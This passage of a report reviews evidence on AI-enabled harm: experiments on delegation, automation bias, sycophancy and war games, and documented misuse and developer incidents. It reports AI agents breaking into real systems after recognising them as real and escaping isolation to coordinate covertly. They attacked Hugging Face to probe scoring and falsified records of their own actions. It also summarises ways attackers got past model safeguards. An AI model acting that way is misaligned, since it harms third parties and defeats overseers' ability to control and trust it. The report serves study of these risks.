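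This experiment had no human participants or control group, so it was not an uplift trial. But when an AI can complete an attack alone, the user contributes little beyond an instruction, so the AI's own score is a better guide to uplift than it is in biology. A simulation can't show how real defenders would respond, and the filters would block some requests in ordinary use. The result is also relevant to human error, because someone who ran such a system for a legitimate security test could unintentionally harm strangers by trusting it to stay within its assignment.

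## Experiments: how people behave when AI acts or advises for them

AI might change what people are willing to do, as well as what they can do. A manager who would never order a clerk to invent debts might tell an AI to recover as much money as possible without asking how it will do so. People might also check their work less carefully when an AI does most of it, or treat an AI's agreement as proof that they are right. Researchers have tested these possibilities in experiments with volunteers, mostly using small sums of money or imaginary cases.

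### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a well-known test of honesty. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and asked them to report the results. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying.

About 95% of the participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to let a simple program report for them. One group wrote rules telling the program what to report for each number, and about 75% of them were honest. Another group chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half chose the honest set. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study by Köbis and colleagues, 801 people could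 choose whether to use the program, and the results were nearly the same among those who did.

Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because nobody has to spell out the lie. That is plausible, but the 15% probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have seemed honest if everyone had set it at random. Someone who chose a middle setting may have seen it as a compromise. Still, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories. Vagueness can't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, since they had to state the lie.

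People usually instruct current AI in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked the AI for more cheating than the human. But the AI models complied much more often than human agents did. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. A similar experiment involved reporting earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models obeyed about 60% of requests to hide all the earnings. Human agents in the two experiments obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing.

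This is fairly direct evidence that replacing staff with AI could remove a source of refusals. But the human agents risked only a few cents, while a Chinese official who refused to seize grain in 1959 risked a purge. People with more to lose would probably obey more often, so the gap in obedience between human staff and AI may be smaller in a real dictatorship than in these experiments.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the newer models tested. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the user's own instructions, worked best. An employer relying on such bans would have to foresee each kind of misconduct, and a user who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to add one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and trained refusals may have changed since.

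Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players often let an AI decide for them when their partners couldn't tell, and average payoffs were about as high as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation in a game where group members lose money unless they contribute enough to a shared fund. The effect of delegation may depend on what the person giving the instructions stands to gain, since people could earn more by cheating in the die-roll test, whereas everyone could gain by cooperating in the shared-fund game.

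### Doctors with a faulty adviser

People can also cause harm by trusting AI too much. Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The courts that relied on Horizon and the officials who defended Robodebt wrongly trusted software.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a strong automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,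 the figures were 82% and 46%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested whether doctors trained in AI are still misled by its errors. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

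The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Good advice may have raised the other group's scores, which would explain part of the difference.

Whether AI helps doctors depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, 82% of the time with correct advice and 46% of the time with wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the mammogram experiment, her accuracy falls to about 71%. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, her accuracy rises to about 81%. In this example, AI improves her accuracy when it is wrong less than about 19% of the time.

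Pathologists did benefit from a more accurate system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which they made 5,264 assessments with AI, and the AI was wrong in only 120 of them. Accuracy fell in 32 assessments (0.6%) and rose in a larger number.

The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which specialists judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

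Trials with chatbots have also had mixed results, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses in a 2024 trial. In a 2025 trial it improved their decisions about patient care, though the doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of these trials, and neither did the novices who used AI to answer biology questions.

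People may behave differently in ordinary clinics than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers found no detectable difference between doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the AI's assessments.

Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. People corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An official who has to explain every disagreement with a computer but can accept its answer with one click also faces extra work to correct a mistake. An organisation could reduce the problem by making it as easy to reject an answer as to accept it.

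### An adviser that agrees

People who ask AI whether they have behaved badly may get a misleading answer. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When the models took a clear position on a set of harmful actions, such as lying and forging signatures, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

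Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether an AI's approval changes how people judge their own conduct. About 1,600 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Another 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that was either approving or disapproving. After these live conversations, people who had talked to the approving AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imaginary conflicts. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

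The experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants reported only their intentions, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later made peace. The researchers also chose fairly mild conflicts for ethical reasons. Still, the results are good evidence that an adviser's attitude in a single conversation can change how people judge their own conduct.

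Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. They also preferred the flattering AI and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make the models more flattering.

Powerful people have always had flatterers, and a leader with several AI advisers might keep the one that agrees with him. Flattering AI could make a bigger difference to junior officials, who currently have to discuss their plans with colleagues who might object. Developers could instead train AI to raise objections, but some users might like it less.

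### Does power corrupt?

Learning from ordinary life whether power changes people is hard, because those who seek it may already be unusually selfish. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by assigning power at random. They made 162 Swiss business students leaders and let them divide money between themselves and other students in the same room. A leader could keep the standard division, make it more equal, or gain 50 points while the followers lost a total of 60.

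Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an extra option that gave them 150 points and reduced their followers' points by 180. With one follower and no extra option, an estimated 39% of leaders took points at their followers' expense. This rose to about 60% with either three followers or the extra option, and to 78% with both.

In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, only 3% of participants said that a responsible leader should take the selfish option. Bendahan and colleagues later gave 72 of the leaders more followers and then the extra option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 19% of those who gained power never took a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those whose power stayed the same. People who scored high on a test of honesty began less selfishly, but gaining power still made them more selfish.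 This effect was stronger in people with high testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but temptation could explain much of what they found, because the extra option tripled the reward for selfishness. In the second experiment, selfish decisions rose only a little when leaders got more followers, and much more when they got the extra option. Having more followers also reduced the harm to each one. A leader who gained 50 points took 60 from a single follower, but only 20 from each of three. People may find it easier to be selfish when the harm is spread across several others.

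If power changes people's character, choosing honest leaders won't be enough. Limiting what any one person can gain by using AI may help if people mainly respond to temptation. The results are a reason for such limits in either case, because even leaders who had scored as honest became more selfish.

Experiments on power have produced mixed results when repeated. In 2010 a widely publicised experiment with 42 people seemed to show that standing in a dominant posture changed their hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, participants felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change. Bendahan and colleagues criticise earlier studies for asking people only to imagine having power, which may lead them to act as they think the researchers expect.

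Their own method avoids this weakness because the leaders really did control other people's money. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes how another team reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The team told half of 206 people that they would be the boss in a group task and the other half that everyone would have equal control, and concluded that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic. These two experiments are better evidence than posture research, but they are still limited evidence for claims about human nature.

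### What AI does in war games

A president might ask an AI for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or went further, in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice this way. In one of those two cases, it had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

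Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all its appearances in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines might have concluded that it was cautious.

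These results are weak evidence about what human leaders would do. The models had no lives or countries to lose, and they were playing characters in a game about escalation. One scenario included a warning that a player's opportunity might never return, which encouraged it to act. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison. Real leaders have been far more restrained in nuclear crises.

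Payne cites a comparison with people in a different game. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Changes in how the researchers described the crisis also strongly affected the models' behavior. These results make aggressive advice a reasonable concern, but an AI that plays a president may behave differently from one that advises a president. The adviser might support whatever the president already wanted to do.

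A leader can also reject advice, as Truman did when his military chiefs wanted control of the atomic bombs. The experiments with doctors suggest that some leaders would accept bad advice, but those doctors had no rival experts to consult. Researchers could study leaders' responses more directly by giving experienced officials either good or flawed AI advice during a crisis exercise.

### From small stakes to rulers and executives

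The most anyone could gain by lying in the die-roll test was 25 cents, because the ten rolls added up to 35 and ten sixes would have made 60. Leaders in the second power experiment earned more, about $59 on average, but nobody could lose their home or their life because of a leader's decision.

Larger stakes could make people behave either better or worse. A ruler has far more to gain than a student, and may believe that losing power would mean prison. But the size of the harm can hold people back, as it seems to have done with Truman. According to Köbis and colleagues, the die-roll test predicts some misconduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, though these offences are not much like starving a minority.

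The results probably apply better to executives and officials who set targets for software. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing program that was marketed as pursuing every opportunity to raise prices, and that fixed prices unlawfully. Managers who use such a program may never have to tell anyone to break the law. But they face legal penalties that the volunteers did not, and their instructions to the program may leave better evidence than a private conversation would. The die-roll results suggest requiring managers to state what a program must not do as well as what it should maximise.

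The experiments with doctors require the least extrapolation, because the participants were doing something close to their normal work, though mostly without real patients. The power experiments require much more. Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders by lot and gave them power for a short time, whereas rulers compete for office and may hold it for decades. Rulers can also dismiss people who object, which none of the students could do.

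## Deployed systems: misuse that has been detected

Some people already use AI systems to steal, spy, harass others and plan attacks. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that run the systems, and the rest from researchers, journalists and campaign groups.

### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins but did not name the victims.

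People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its value for espionage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That percentage describes how the group divided its work, not how much more it achieved with AI. A state could have hired more hackers, and the group mostly used standard tools that anyone can download. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

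Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared. They complained that it included no technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have compared with their own records. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic could see what the group had asked Claude to do and had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards, so the outline is probably right. But the account also advertised Claude's abilities, and no outsider seems to have verified the 80–90% figure.

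The attackers got past the safeguards at first by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the campaign into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, and Anthropic banned their accounts over the next ten days. By then they had apparently passed some of their access to other teams, which the bans could not undo.

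Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that criminals and activists were using AI in much the same way. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had AI agents do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This case is stronger evidence of uplift than the spying campaign because criminals can't draw on a state's staff, although ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts.

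Other evidence suggests that most criminals have gained less. Researchers from three British universities analysed 97,895 threads on underground forums, according to Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*. They found that criminals used AI mainly in schemes that need little skill, such as spam and romance scams, and that most tricks for getting around safeguards soon stopped working. Both findings could be true, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and the most capable criminals may not discuss their methods on forums.

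### Help for armed groups

The jihadist group Boko Haram has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of the group's use of AI, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions had set up units to put commanders' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign jihadists brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to use the chatbots and get around their refusals.

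Former members said AI had helped them identify captured weapons, make bombs more powerful and review failed attacks. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that another former member told Juelich they had used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches.

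The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members may credit AI with improvements that came from practice or from their foreign trainers. But people from two rival factions described similar units and training, so they probably didn't invent them. Boko Haram's bomb-makers had more to gain than the novices in the laboratory trial, because they already had materials and experience and could quickly test the advice.

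Safeguards slowed the group down but did not stop it. The chatbots sometimes refused, and trained members then rephrased the request, asked their foreign contacts for help or switched accounts. Most of this happened in 2023 and 2024, so current models may be harder to misuse.

In a more recent test, Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). It judged 32% of the answers usable, and 42% when it presented the same requests as research. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Much of this information is available elsewhere online. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, worries more about chatbots acting as coaches than about them replacing manuals.

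Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used several copies of Claude, in place of human engineers, to write, research and review guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The company has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon.

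### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Neither estimate shows how many of the people had consented.

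People could make such images before, but they needed an editing program or a specialised app. Grok let them do it with one public comment, and the number of people who took part suggests many will humiliate a stranger if it takes almost no effort. This is some evidence that AI could increase the number of people who act on a harmful motive, though presumably very few of these users would have considered killing anyone.

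Better safeguards could have prevented much of this, since other companies' chatbots routinely refused such requests. In January 2026, X first limited image generation on its network to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from depicting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations.

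### Surveillance and deception

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a system meant to monitor nearly everyone in the country with a phone. It covered about 25 million SIM cards across all three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the consultant had Claude design the system to write a dossier on any phone number without requiring one.

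Human Rights Watch has documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures by Mali's security services. Anthropic doesn't say whether the services have used the system against anyone. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban didn't affect the system, which runs on local computers with other AI models.

AI has also replaced the staff that large frauds used to need. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages on dating apps under the names of more than 4,700 invented people. At least 25,000 real people talked to them. If one employee could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 employees working every day. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, so the safeguards missed the fraud. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but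 stayed in character.

Propagandists use AI too, though their success is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes campaigns from Russia and Iran. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, and its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI gave the campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles with real news outlets under false names.

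Even the operators' own reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. Another Russian campaign, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively few people.

### Biological research that could serve a weapon

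Anthropic's 2026 report includes five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. All the scientists had broken the company's access rules by evading its ban on users in their countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it reports no harm.

Anthropic's filters worked best on the kind of research they were designed to stop. They blocked a request for help with a funding application for work that could make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more dangerous. The researchers normally reached American models through a service that hid their location. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the service, but its operator returned within days and later configured the service to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of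 messages with Claude about experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models limited this researcher to weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.

The filters did little to stop the other three projects. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The other two concerned venoms and toxins and had largely medical aims, but one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports. Anthropic says its filters are meant to keep known weapons out of the hands of novices. It doesn't think a filter can reliably distinguish an expert who wants to make a medicine from one who wants to make a poison, so it recommends vetting users as well.

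These scientists have more in common with the staff of the Soviet programme, many of whom didn't know its purpose, than with Aum Shinrikyo. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, not that an attack is imminent. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

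David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them. He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case it reported. But the company could only report cases it had detected, so this doesn't show how often it catches misuse. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

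### What companies miss

A company sees only what happens on its own systems, and it chooses which cases to publish. It has reasons to hide embarrassing failures and to publish stories that make its models look powerful or its rivals look dangerous.

The cases a company finds are also a biased sample. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators caught them. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware and similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure doesn't show what undetected abusers were doing. Suppose a company has 900 clumsy abusers and 100 skilled ones, and catches half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. It would find 450 clumsy abusers and 5 skilled ones, so skilled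 abusers would make up about 1% of its cases but 10% of all abusers.

Better detection can also look like more misuse. If 1,000 people misuse a system every year and the company goes from detecting 10% of them to detecting 30%, its annual count rises from 100 to 300 even though misuse hasn't increased.

Nobody can monitor most use of open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism found that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). People can also copy a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in such copying (OKDIARIO, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, 2026). The copy may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. Published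 cases therefore probably understate total misuse, but they don't show how much of the unpublished misuse does serious harm.

### How incident databases count

An incident database can combine cases from many companies, but its total depends on what it counts. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news reports, classifies an event as an incident if AI played a pivotal role in harm that has happened, and as a hazard if the harm is only possible. Other relevant news is classified as "complementary information".

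It is hard to establish from a news story that AI played a pivotal role. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) counts as an incident because chatbots gave terrorists information that "facilitates" harm. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) says that AI directly improved the group's capabilities, a more definite claim than the one in Juelich's study. However, an AI wrote the summary in the Boko Haram entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. The two entries date from the same week, so a burst of press coverage may raise the incident count faster than new attacks do.

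A fire in California in January 2025 killed 12 people, and accounts differ on how the man accused of starting it had used ChatGPT. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes a study's claim that he had used it to plan the arson. According to DW, he had used it to make pictures of burning cities and had asked who would be legally responsible for a fire caused by a cigarette. By DW's account, AI does not seem to have helped him start a fire.

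Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" and links them to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported a notable rise that year in attackers who used AI to prepare, but chatbot use has also grown in the general population. If half of all adults used a chatbot, about half of all attackers would probably have used one even if it gave them no help.

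### Has AI help led to a mass-casualty attack?

No public evidence shows that any mass-casualty attack would have failed or killed far fewer people without help from AI. There also appears to be no public case of anyone using AI to carry out a biological attack.

Some people who killed others had used chatbots beforehand, including the attacker in a mass shooting at a school in British Columbia in February 2026. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says that the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the shooting, and that OpenAI did not contact local police although its safety team had recommended it. DW reported in July that the province would sue the company. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have warned the police, whether or not ChatGPT made the attack deadlier.

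Some writers use the term "mass casualty" loosely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says that chatbots have already helped people carry out "mass casualty events", and cites the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, which killed only the man responsible.

In attacks with guns or knives, technical advice may matter less than encouragement. A man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II told a chatbot that he believed killing her was his purpose, and it replied that this was "very wise". Emily Klein, who studies online extremism, told DW that AI can move people toward violence faster by validating their grievances, but that there isn't necessarily evidence that it is creating more terrorists.

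## Deployed systems: mistakes by developers and operators

Companies that try to stop others from misusing their AI have also accidentally caused harm with it. In most known cases, people set something up badly and the AI then did something nobody wanted. Better procedures can correct the setup mistakes, but changing the AI's behavior may require different training.

### Two popular chatbots

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief mistake could affect many people.

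After GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI first explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, a statement the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. This is a simple case of goal misspecification, since flattery can please users without doing them any good. The error was mostly human, because OpenAI had trained the model to please and then released it. OpenAI promised to change its training methods, but the temptation to train models that flatter remains, since Cheng and colleagues later found that people prefer them.

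Less than three weeks after that release, someone changed the standing instructions that Elon Musk's company xAI gives its chatbot, Grok. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process, and promised more checks on its employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February.

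Most of the fault here lies with people, since Grok was responding to its new instructions. If xAI's account is right, whoever changed them broke the rules for access, which makes this misuse. The company's own error was a review process that an employee could get around. Two months later Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to the instructions seemed to have encouraged the toxic content (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Checks on unauthorised changes would not have prevented this if xAI had approved the new instructions.

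### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. In one kind of test, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its Claude models that these tests were simulations with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the models did have internet access.

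In July 2026 Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models behaved once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
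- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

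The human errors were ordinary. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs during them, and the instructions didn't tell Claude which systems were off limits. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude was following its instructions and had been misinformed about where it was.

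That defence works well for the research model but badly for Opus 4.7. People would expect a human security tester to stop on realising he was inside a stranger's database, whatever his employer had told him. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short. The company is cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but it admits that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also faced different situations.

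Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Google seems to have had a similar problem in May 2026, when Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened a month before.

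### The break-in at Hugging Face

Anthropic began its review because of a much larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have and relied on isolating them from the internet and from each other.

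The isolation had been failing for two months. The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and on 12 May one of them used it to leave a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents began to reply. In late May an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages, but the people who later handled the problem didn't realize how significant the messages were.

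On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

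Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected OpenAI to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private collections of code.

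Many agents carried on even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated, then went ahead after another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

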